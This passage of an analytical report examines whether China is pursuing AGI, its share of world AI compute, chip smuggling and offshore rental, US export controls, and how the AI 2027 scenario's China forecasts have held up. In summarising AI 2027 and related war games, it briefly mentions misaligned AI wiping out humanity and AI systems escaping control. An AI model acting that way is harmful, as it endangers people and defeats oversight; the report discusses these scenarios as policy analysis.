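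| Alibaba's cloud and AI hardware, yearly | $17.5 billion | Amazon's capital spending in 2024 | $77.8 billion | 4.4 to 1 |
| Alibaba's investment in Moonshot | $1 billion | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $14 billion | 14 to 1 |

None of the first four figures covers only AGI spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses. The Bank of China's trillion yuan over five years includes loans and insurance, and it also covers robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials. The Skeptic emphasizes the breadth of the bank's plan, arguing that Stargate was one concentrated bet on compute, whereas cautious state banks would spread their money over many mature technologies. The difference in scale remains. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion, more than 12 times Alibaba's entire three-year plan.

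The Believer's better arguments concern people with access to Xi. Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". Unlike 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, "strong AI" is hard to read as a multipurpose chatbot. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the premier's next work report contained little for Liang beyond AI+ and wider use of large models. Regulators had also made Baidu, the search company, wait months in 2023 for permission to open its chatbot to the public, which a government in a hurry would not have done.

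ChinaTalk awards the debate to the Skeptic, above all on government policy, and finds "no clear evidence" that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. This verdict covers intent but not capability. The debate counts as believers only people who expect AI to surpass humans in nearly every field within years rather than decades, so a government that wanted AGI by 2045 and funded it patiently would not qualify.

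In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and regard today's methods as promising but probably insufficient. They are also unsure whether the top leaders consider AGI desirable. In their account, the government wants AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, and has therefore tried to supply data and compute to smaller firms as well as large ones. Their main evidence on the state's role is the Party's 2024 reform resolution, which led to a law in April 2025 promising private companies stronger protection. A state preparing to take over its AI industry would be unlikely to pass such a law, although it could change course later. The article says that leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, but it predates the Five-Year Plan. AGI is now a national research topic, though still without a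 target.

State television's headline on the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI also called for an "application-oriented" approach, according to *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart repeats a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel in Washington: if Xi believed what American AI companies say about their technology, he should find even a slim American lead almost intolerable, so why had relations not become much worse? One plausible answer is that Xi does not believe the companies, and another is that he does and is quietly working on the problem.

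Brookings describes China as running parallel races in efficiency, adoption and physical products, which also suggests that it is not sprinting to AGI. Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion gives a theoretical reason to take these races seriously. But Brookings attributes the pattern both to government policy and to the shortage of chips and money, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese companies would do with more chips or money.

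### Jamestown's case, checked against the Chinese

The Jamestown Foundation thinks the usual contrast between AGI and adoption is a mistake because Beijing wants both. In its view, adoption brings growth, revenue and political legitimacy, while frontier research brings independence from foreign technology. If this is right, even many documents about AI in factories would not show that China had given up on AGI. The argument is a good one, because American companies also sell AI to businesses while they pursue AGI, and nobody takes their sales as a sign that they don't care about it.

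Jamestown traces a continuous policy back to 2017. In 2018 Xi told scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. In 2023 the city introduced measures to pool compute from several cloud providers, fund research on large models and look for new paths to 通用人工智能. Inner Mongolia and Anhui province held competitions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai divided the subject into fields such as robotics and brain-inspired AI. According to Jamestown, this goal entered national planning with the AI+ plan.

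The local evidence is fairly strong. The Beijing institute's purpose matches any ordinary definition of AGI, and the city's 2023 measures have 通用人工智能 in their title. ChinaTalk's Skeptic objects that the fine print of such local programmes is about health care, traffic and government services. That is a fair description of the programmes, but not of the institute.

The national evidence is weaker, and some of it depends on the translation. Jamestown reports that the State Council urged companies to adopt operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese sentence in the State Council's plan has only 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Jamestown added the word "general". At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry asked its officials to plan for 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), and Jamestown concludes that the meeting wrote AGI into industrial strategy. Jamestown concedes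 that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. It quotes Xi's call to seize the initiative at the April 2025 Politburo session and finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, but does not mention the "application-oriented" approach in the headline about the session.

The evidence that AGI was a central aim of the state was weak when Jamestown made that case. The Five-Year Plan is now better evidence than any available in 2025, but its word "explore" is much weaker than the "top-priority project" that Jamestown describes.

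### Several routes to AGI

Western analysts may also be looking for the wrong kind of project. American companies mostly hope to reach AGI by scaling up language models and having AI write the code for its successors. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect intelligence to require contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has described a version of this approach in which developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict what will happen around it, then give it hands and feet. The results of its actions become training data, and the cycle repeats. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, also considers robotics crucial for AI to understand the physical world.

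China's leaders listen to people with such views. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to their surroundings. The Five-Year Plan's list of agents, robots and cooperating AI systems also resembles the path to AGI that leading scientists had been describing. On this view of AGI, some of the robot funding that sceptics count as practical spending is also AGI spending.

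But the same budget fits either interpretation. Qian, who calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", thinks the state supports robots mainly because of low birth rates and a shrinking workforce, and that scientists then describe their AGI research in AI+ terms to win support.

American Affairs reaches a similar view through a different argument. It finds three schools of thought in China. One wants to scale up language models, another prefers robots, and a third, perhaps more influential, sees AI as something like electricity, whose benefits go to those who apply it. It judges that the central government has not chosen among them and funds all three. It also says there are new reasons to think officials take superintelligence seriously, but it cites Qian's article for this, so it is not independent support.

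### What the companies want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. "Our destination is AGI," Liang has said of DeepSeek. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, according to ChinaTalk, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wants to lead the world in it. Alibaba's Wu Yongming made a commercial case for it, arguing that wages make up about half of world output, so a company that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. But Baidu's Robin Li considers today's AI far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, would rather solve practical problems.

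These statements show what a few founders want, and founders have investors to impress. They are poor evidence of what the state wants, because it does not tell companies which models to build. Charles Sun, a Yale fellow who contributed to DigiChina's forum, describes a system in which companies save money by following official priorities. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs at some data centres that use Chinese chips. These incentives favour Chinese chips and wider use of AI, and Sun mentions none for reaching AGI.

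The line between state and company has become less clear in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that DeepSeek, previously funded by its parent hedge fund, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from investors that included the national AI fund. State money now supports a company whose declared purpose is AGI. But Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own to keep control, and Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek could have taken far more from state funds if it had wanted to become a national champion.

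Some Chinese developers are also working on AI that improves itself, usually without calling it that. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how its agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. By February 2026 AI was writing 80% of the new code at MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial. Qian considers both to be examples of what American laboratories would call recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. But the institute described its work in terms of agents and AI+ adoption targets, and MiniMax mentioned the subject only in passing.

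Qian's examples weaken every argument that rests on the wording of Chinese documents, including the sceptics' arguments. A company that automates its programming to save money may end up with much the same system as one that does so to reach AGI. But the chip shortage still limits self-improvement. A system can propose a hundred designs in a weekend, but developers have to train the promising ones at full size to learn whether they are any good.

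### Unwilling or unable?

China might be spending less on AGI because its leaders do not want it, because they want it later, or because they want it now but lack the chips. The reason matters to the argument about the compute gap. If chips are the obstacle, American export controls are working as their supporters claim, and relaxing them could start a race. If the leaders are not interested, the controls are restricting chips for an effort that Beijing has not chosen to make.

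Low spending is consistent with all three explanations, so it can't show which is right. Decisions that the shortage does not force on Beijing are better evidence. The clearest is its limit on imports of Nvidia's H200, which Brookings also attributes to a wish to favour Chinese chipmakers. In *Kimi and Xi*, Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, attributes the limit to Beijing's expectation that AGI is far off. China has gone without foreign goods before to build up its own industries, and if AGI is far off, it has time to do so again. The limit suggests that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI, but Beijing may still want to build it in the 2030s, on chips that Washington could not cut off.

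The way China uses its existing chips is a second clue. ChinaTalk's Believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get them. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. The chip shortage therefore cannot fully explain the lack of large clusters. Commercial rivalry may be part of the reason. When ChinaTalk's writers tried in July 2026 to think of a case in which China's big technology companies had cooperated, Zhang could not come up with one. The state could overrule these rivalries but has not chosen to.

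Preference and chip shortage also overlap as explanations. Qian suggests that developers who are short of chips have good reason to favour theories of AGI in which chips matter less and factories and robots matter more. Their apparent preference may therefore have begun as a constraint, and might not survive a large increase in supply. Such an increase would be the best test. If Chinese companies received a million more advanced chips and used nearly all of them for chatbots, factories and cars, the sceptics would be right about preferences. If the companies built a single enormous training cluster instead, that would suggest that only the shortage had held China back.

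### ChinaTalk's test in late 2026

At the end of the 2025 debate, ChinaTalk said it might change its view if it saw the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources while changing their tone in public statements".

Beijing has centralised some planning. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes for DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan continues a national computing network that sends work to underused data centres, and that it gives the central government more say over where new ones go. She calls this pooling, but the network helps many users find spare capacity rather than gathering the country's chips into one project. It might make it easier to concentrate the chips later, because the state would know where they were and how busy they were.

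In most other respects compute remains dispersed. Cities compete for AI companies with vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute, according to American Affairs. Guizhou, a poor province that has specialised in data centres, has the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s spread over more than fifty sites, roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at one site in Memphis. In July 2025 Xi complained about duplication, asking whether every province had to go into AI, computing power and electric cars. A year later official media were still praising variety, and Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) called the system "locally tailored but nationally coordinated".

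Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*, reports that Beijing, apparently the city and not the national government, plans to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026. An H100 delivers about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and about four at its highest 8-bit rating. The target therefore equals between 12,500 and 50,000 H100e, at most 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nothing on the public record resembles the national project in *AI 2027*, and the first half of ChinaTalk's test has not been met.

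The official tone has changed, but it hardly suggests a race to AGI. The Five-Year Plan includes AGI, and Xi talks about thinking machines and loss of control. But he also supports open-source models, which a government trying to reach AGI first would have reason to keep to itself. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Schaefer expects tighter rules and more testing before release. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* concludes that Beijing still treats AI as a normal technology, to be made cheap and spread widely, like the internet.

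They think this might not last. Schneider thinks the government could change its mind quickly if a Chinese model proved as dangerous as the strongest American ones. The group considered a scenario in which the state partly nationalises the company that builds such a model, keeps the full version and releases a weaker one to the public. Three of them put the chance of this at 15%.

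## AI 2027's forecast of Chinese compute and its authors' reply

In *AI 2027*, Beijing makes the policy shift that ChinaTalk's writers thought unlikely, and from mid-2026 it pools most of the country's compute at DeepCent. Chinese spies are already passing on American code and algorithmic secrets, and they later steal the weights of a leading OpenBrain model. Even so, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028.

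Both endings depend on the short lag. In one, the rivalry pushes both countries to cut corners on safety, and AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, the Americans use their few months' lead for safety research, which happens to succeed, and then negotiate a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that this second ending shows "humanity getting quite lucky". If China were two years behind, the Americans would need less luck. The size of the lag therefore affects both what governments should do and who would win.

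### From a fivefold gap to a close race

Many readers complained that the scenario underrated China. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project replied that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if Chinese production grew and smugglers remained as successful.

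The authors supported this with two estimates. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls had raised the cost of their compute by about 60%. If American companies paid the uncontrolled price, China was adding compute at 0.25 ÷ 1.6, or about 16%, of the American rate, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1 in America's favor. The ratio for existing compute was 5 to 1, so the estimates imply that China's share would fall slowly.

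The authors reconciled a fivefold compute gap with a lag of three to six months by comparing single projects. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's total and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The authors assumed that China would start pooling its compute in 2026 and put 10% of the world's total, two thirds of its national stock, into one project. They expected the leading American company to have 15% to 20% by then, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

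The table varies how much compute China pools. Its last column roughly converts the gap into time, which is not the authors' own method. It shows how long the Chinese project would take to reach the American leader's present compute if the project's compute tripled every year, as the world's stock did in 2025. This conversion leaves out theft and better algorithms.

| Chips in the Chinese project | Share of world compute | American leader's advantage | Time to reach the leader's present compute |
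|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of China's total (*AI 2027*) | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times | 4 to 8 months |
| Half | 7.5% | 2 to 2.7 times | 8 to 11 months |
| A third | 5% | 3 to 4 times | 12 to 15 months |
| A fifth | 3% | 5 to 6.7 times | 18 to 21 months |
| DeepSeek's alone | 1% | 15 to 20 times | 30 to 33 months |

If Beijing pools China's chips, compute alone gives a lag close to the one in the scenario. Without pooling, DeepSeek would be about two and a half years behind. The short lag therefore depends on the political assumption that Beijing will take chips from many owners and give them to one project.

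The bottom row understates China's strength because it compares a start-up, DeepSeek, with Google. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI, which on the authors' figures had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. China also has large technology companies, and Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the biggest of them leases a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. If it has the same share of the country's AI chips, that company is already in the fourth row without state help.

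The AI Futures Project called its assumptions conservative. It assumed that Washington would keep enforcing its controls badly, that China would centralise almost all its compute while America centralised hardly any, and that China would nearly finish doing so by 2027. Relaxing any of these assumptions would widen the American lead. This is a fair answer to people who expected China to win, but assumptions that favour China can also make the race look closer than it will be, and the scenario is frightening because the race is close.

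The authors also used the figures to argue for better enforcement of the chip controls. They thought it could turn a slight American lead in 2027, shrinking to almost nothing by 2030, into a strong one that lasted until 2035 or later. They wrote that anyone who believed their scenario should rank enforcement above even national defence. The agency responsible had a budget of about $200 million, and the authors thought a few hundred million more could decide the race. They said they would prefer an international agreement to a race.

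### What the critics disputed

China specialists mostly objected to the idea that China would pool its chips in a national project. Kyle Chan made the same case as Brookings when he told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that China is running several AI races at once. A government that mainly wants AI put to use has little reason to take chips from hundreds of companies that are already using it and give them to one laboratory.

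In 2025 Kokotajlo thought governments would become alarmed about AI gradually. He told 80,000 Hours that this was already happening in many of them, and that they would eventually regard another country's intelligence explosion much as they regard a hostile neighbour's nuclear weapons programme. He may be right, but this makes the forecast harder to test, because Xi's remarks about loss of control could count as partial alarm. Only a fully alarmed government would be likely to seize its companies' chips, and *AI 2027*'s forecast depended on that beginning in 2026.

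Another critic, a commenter on an internet forum, wrote in 2025 that the scenario's compute forecast barely covered Chinese production, although Huawei had just announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its chips so closely that they can work as one large machine. One of the scenario's authors replied that the forecast did estimate China's total compute, including domestic chips, legal imports and smuggled chips, and put it well behind in 2027. The author added that Huawei's system was only about half as cost-efficient as American equipment and that American companies were investing four to five times as much.

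This answers the objection that the total was wrong, but not that readers couldn't see how much of it China was expected to make. The omission has mattered little so far, because *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The author who replied also thought China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute and AI after 2030.

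A third participant in the same discussion calculated that Huawei had enough imported parts for about 1.1 million chips. Combined in a single system, these would have matched the data centre that OpenAI planned to finish in Abilene, Texas, in the summer of 2026. The commenter thought Huawei was much more likely to sell them piecemeal.

Other critics thought the authors undervalued Chinese talent, and the authors replied that a shortage of compute limits what extra researchers can achieve.

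### How the China story reached Chinese readers

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examined nine Chinese items from the first days after publication. Many left out the race with America or toned it down. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, printed a timeline that kept the forecast that superhuman AI might arrive in 2027 but omitted every reference to China. A video account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, stopping before the part about China.

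Writers who kept the story handled it carefully. One blogger described the theft of the model and the consolidation of Chinese research, but wrote "East Big" (东大) instead of China. In the most faithful summary, which had 24 views, the writer called the whole scenario science fiction. A writer on Tencent News kept the mid-2026 entry, in which China fully awakens, and joked that it had surely woken up ahead of schedule.

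People spoke more freely on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario drew about 155,000 views. Many commenters resented that it cast China as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. The later recommendations in *Why America Wins* support that suspicion, but the forecast could still be accurate.

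The scenario's website remained accessible in China, although it describes a coup against the Party. The survey suggests watching whether this changes, because if Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, censors might block such forecasts more consistently and an official line on AGI might appear. The idea is sensible, but access to the forecasts is weak evidence of the leadership's views. Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and almost nobody was reading these posts, so the censors would probably have ignored them whatever the leadership thought of AGI. The thin coverage also doesn't show that the scenario had no influence in Beijing, because officials who follow the subject can read it in English.

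### China's share in late 2026

ChinaTalk reached its total of 2.8 million H100e by adding up four sources:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

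China's share of world compute is 14% if the rented chips are counted, almost exactly what *AI 2027* forecast. But its authors described their figures as a geographical breakdown, which suggests that the 9% share without those chips is the fairer comparison. By that measure, *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated China's share.

AI 2027's assumption about smuggling has held up fairly well. ChinaTalk's median estimates of smuggled compute are 140,000 H100e for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025, so the quantity more than doubled while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and calls this about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's table gives a similar share if Epoch's median replaces its two-year sum of 452,000, since the total inside China then comes to about 2 million.

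All these estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000, but it rose by 30% after news of a single case, an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk also worked from the opposite direction, estimating how much compute China's AI workloads need, and again got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, although the second method involves even more guesswork. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put national AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. At the H100's 16-bit rating of one petaflop, that equals about 1.59 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

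Newer estimates suggest China's share is falling. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects Chinese developers to have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, including what they rent. If ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million doubled during 2026, China's share would be about 12%, and if it tripled, about 8%.

Investment figures also suggest a widening gap. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI buildout at 15% to 20% of American investment, so the United States is spending five to nearly seven times as much, not four. Rhodium expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double in 2026 to $139 billion and reach $193 billion in 2027. But investment figures somewhat understate China's compute, because when a Chinese company rents chips from Oracle in Malaysia, the investment is counted as Oracle's.

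### Compute rented abroad

In October 2026 the South China Morning Post reported IFP's projection that China's rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to the Russian trade publication ServerNews, IFP projected that China would have 8.8 million H100e in total at the end of 2027, with American-designed chips supplying about 65%. Rented chips would grow from less than a quarter of the total to nearly a third. ChinaTalk also gives a figure of 2.8 million, but it covers all of China's compute at an earlier date.

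IFP had a reason to stress the problem because it wanted Washington to restrict cloud access, but its figure for 2026 matches ChinaTalk's, and the contracts are large. Tencent is reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips from Oracle in South-East Asia for about $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, 43% below the usual price of renting an H100. Neither company has said which chips they are, so outsiders cannot convert the deal into H100e.

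Analysts have disagreed about what Chinese companies can use rented chips for. ChinaTalk thought long-distance delays would probably prevent large training runs. A reader objected that distance hardly matters for training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The reader seems to have been right about distance. In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported, from interviews with people in the industry, that many Chinese companies had settled on training abroad and serving users at home. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

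Chinese customers could legally rent chips abroad in most cases because American export law covered the movement of goods. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and keep them there while a Chinese customer sent it work over the internet. Caijing listed the main exceptions, such as customers already under American sanctions and companies that hid their real owners.

In November 2026 Washington closed much of this route. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) writes in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* that data centres abroad now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. The rule covers the companies' foreign subsidiaries but exempts some recommendation systems for shopping and social media. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year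 or more if it loses all foreign compute. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

IFP projected the trend from before the rule, so 2.8 million now better describes what China would have gained if Washington had done nothing. 정 also reports IFP's estimate that smuggled chips supply about 22% of Chinese compute. Smuggling may increase as renting gets harder. The Commerce Department plans to expand its staff of export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

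Rented chips would also be hard to include in the national project that *AI 2027* describes. Beijing can order a Chinese company to hand over its servers, but it can't order Oracle to hand over servers in Malaysia, and Washington can cut off access to those. Without the roughly 1 million H100e it rents, China would have about 3.6 million to pool at the end of 2026. If Beijing pooled two thirds of that, as the scenario imagines, the project would have 2.4 million. That would be 4% of world compute if the world total tripled during the year, or 6% if it doubled. A leading American company with 15% to 20% would have 2.5 to 5 times as much.

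### A short lag without pooling

There is no public sign that this pooling has begun. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres belonging to over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These figures cover data centres of every kind, so they are better evidence of how dispersed the industry is than of anything about AI chips.

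Evidence on the largest sites is more direct. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Beijing could conceivably link many smaller sites in secret, but a giant centre of the kind in *AI 2027* would be hard to hide from satellites. The scenario's start date of 2026 therefore looks wrong, though a frightened government could still move quickly in 2027.

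China's best models are not years behind even though China has not pooled its compute, so compute cannot be the only factor. According to ServerNews, IFP found that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training as China, while the leading Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. A 16-fold gap would take two and a half years to close if compute tripled every year. This six-and-a-half-month lag is close to the scenario's, although the compute ratio is nearer to the one in the table's bottom row.

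IFP says distillation is much of the reason the gap has stayed small. Beijing rejects the American accusation that Chinese companies use it maliciously. The AI Futures Project had given another explanation in its reply to the critics. It said all the big companies in both countries were within about a year of one another because rivals constantly pick up each other's methods from published papers, from talking to each other's models and from hiring each other's staff. So AI 2027 forecast the lag well but overstated the role of pooling in keeping it small.

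Distillation might not help Chinese developers keep up during an intelligence explosion, because it works on models that outsiders can use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes the decisive progress with models it has not released. A Chinese developer would then have to steal the weights or do the research itself, and a 16-fold shortage of compute would slow that research. The lag between released models is also weak evidence of what American companies have kept internal. A six-month lead at the start could grow much larger once Chinese developers had nothing left to copy.

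Kokotajlo still thought theft "quite plausible" in 2025. Security experts at the AI companies had told him that the Chinese state had probably penetrated the companies already and could take what it really wanted. He said the companies were not trying very hard to prevent this, because strict access controls would slow their researchers and give rivals an advantage. His sources were in a good position to know, but they were telling him what they assumed and named no stolen model.

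### From beating China to a deal with China

In the same interview Kokotajlo described the war games that the authors had run while writing *AI 2027*. About ten people played the American president, the Chinese leadership, the companies and the AI systems themselves. In probably most of the games, the players representing the two governments wanted an agreement, because each feared misaligned AI and the other side's progress. But they rarely trusted each other enough to make one, as each suspected the other of planning to keep a secret data centre. These games reflect what informed Westerners think Chinese leaders would do, and China specialists dispute those assumptions.

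*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in the summer of 2026, turns this into a proposal. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, publish their AI research and inspect each other's data centres. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040. The group puts the chance of something like this at 5% to 20%.

The authors' advice has changed considerably since 2025. *Why America Wins* advised readers who cared about the arms race to widen America's lead. Plan A argues that other countries and companies should catch up with the frontier, because nobody should have a monopoly on very powerful AI. Its shorter list of policies includes "enforcing or repealing" the export controls that had once seemed worth more attention than national defence. But the authors also said in 2025 that they would be happiest with an agreement, so their aims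 have changed less than their advice.

Plan A depends on counting chips. It estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and argues that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. China is the hardest case. If IFP is right that a fifth of China's compute is smuggled, that is about 1 million H100e, or more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could find them. Beijing would still have to declare chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, and Washington would have to let China keep them.

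If the deal collapses, the plan also requires both sides to destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, so that neither can race ahead with the extra compute. This would restore the balance that existed when they signed. If the United States still had several times China's compute at signing, Beijing would be agreeing to return to a losing position. It might find that hard to accept, particularly if it expected its own chipmakers to have caught up by the time the deal collapsed.

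Plan A assumes that without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The authors had once expected weak enforcement to erase America's lead by that year, so a deal then would be between near equals. Kokotajlo himself expects faster progress. In the July interview, his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and he and his colleagues shortened their forecasts again in November 2026.

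Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about who should move first. In Plan A, almost nothing important happens until China signs. He told Lawfare in August that he possibly regretted this, because American hawks say the United States cannot regulate AI until China does, and he thinks it is more realistic for the United States to set its own rules first and then invite China to match them. He told Rodriguez and Cox that this is less risky than it sounds, because Chinese progress "largely piggybacks" on American progress and would slow down with it.

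The short lag and the wide gap in compute both support him up to a point. A follower that learns mainly by copying would run out of things to copy about six months after the leader stopped. It would then have to do its own research with far fewer chips, which would slow it but not stop it. A brief American pause would probably give up little of the lead that matters, but one that lasted into the 2030s would give China time to solve its chip problem.

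## From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3: can talent and efficiency replace chips?

The United States has about five times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. Many critics of the AGI scenarios conclude that good engineers can make up for missing chips, and that chip counts therefore exaggerate the difference in what each country's AI can do.

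This objection looked strongest in mid-2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Its analysts wrote that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies may give up some performance for efficiency. In April, Caixin Global (2026) had reported a gap of only 2.7%, based on Stanford University's AI Index. Percentages like these can understate the gap, though. A model that scores 90% on a test scores only about 6% lower than one that gets 96%, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

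Some arithmetic also supports the objection. Developers improve their models by adding chips and finding methods that get more out of each chip. Suppose that a developer's compute and efficiency both triple every year, and that new methods reach everyone at once. The useful work its chips can do then grows ninefold a year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's chips would reach the leader's present level in about 9 months, half the time it would need if only the number of chips grew. With a sixteenth of the chips, it would need 15 months. The Institute for Progress found a 16-fold gap in training compute, but a lag of only six and a half months. On these assumptions, something else is saving Chinese developers eight or nine months. It could be talent, copying from American models, or more American chips than the estimates allow for.

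### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek made the case for efficiency famous. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by rewarding V3 for correct answers until it learned to reason at length before replying. Both models came close to the leading American ones, and news reports put the cost at $6 million.

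That figure covers V3's final training run and, as DeepSeek stated, excludes its earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek reported that the run used about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. The run took less than two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

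The other figure in circulation, $1.6 billion, is an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis of what DeepSeek had spent on servers alone. The firm put the cost of operating them at roughly another $944 million. The AI Futures Project presented the $1.6 billion as "the real cost", as if it corrected the first figure. But the two figures measure different things, since DeepSeek also used the same servers for experiments, other models and answering users.

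Both figures are useful if compared with the equivalent American ones. The $6 million shows that DeepSeek's engineers could train a strong model on few chips, with slower connections between them than American companies had. The $1.6 billion shows that the company was not short of compute. The AI Futures Project says DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the controls took hold. The project expected such successes to become rarer.

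V3 is also compatible with a very large compute gap, because China could produce a few excellent models with a tiny share of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and an H800 does almost as much arithmetic as an H100. In principle, OpenAI's chips could supply the 2.79 million chip-hours for V3 in under two hours. Nobody could actually train a model that fast, but one such run needs very little of a large company's compute.

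### Would more talent make up for fewer chips?

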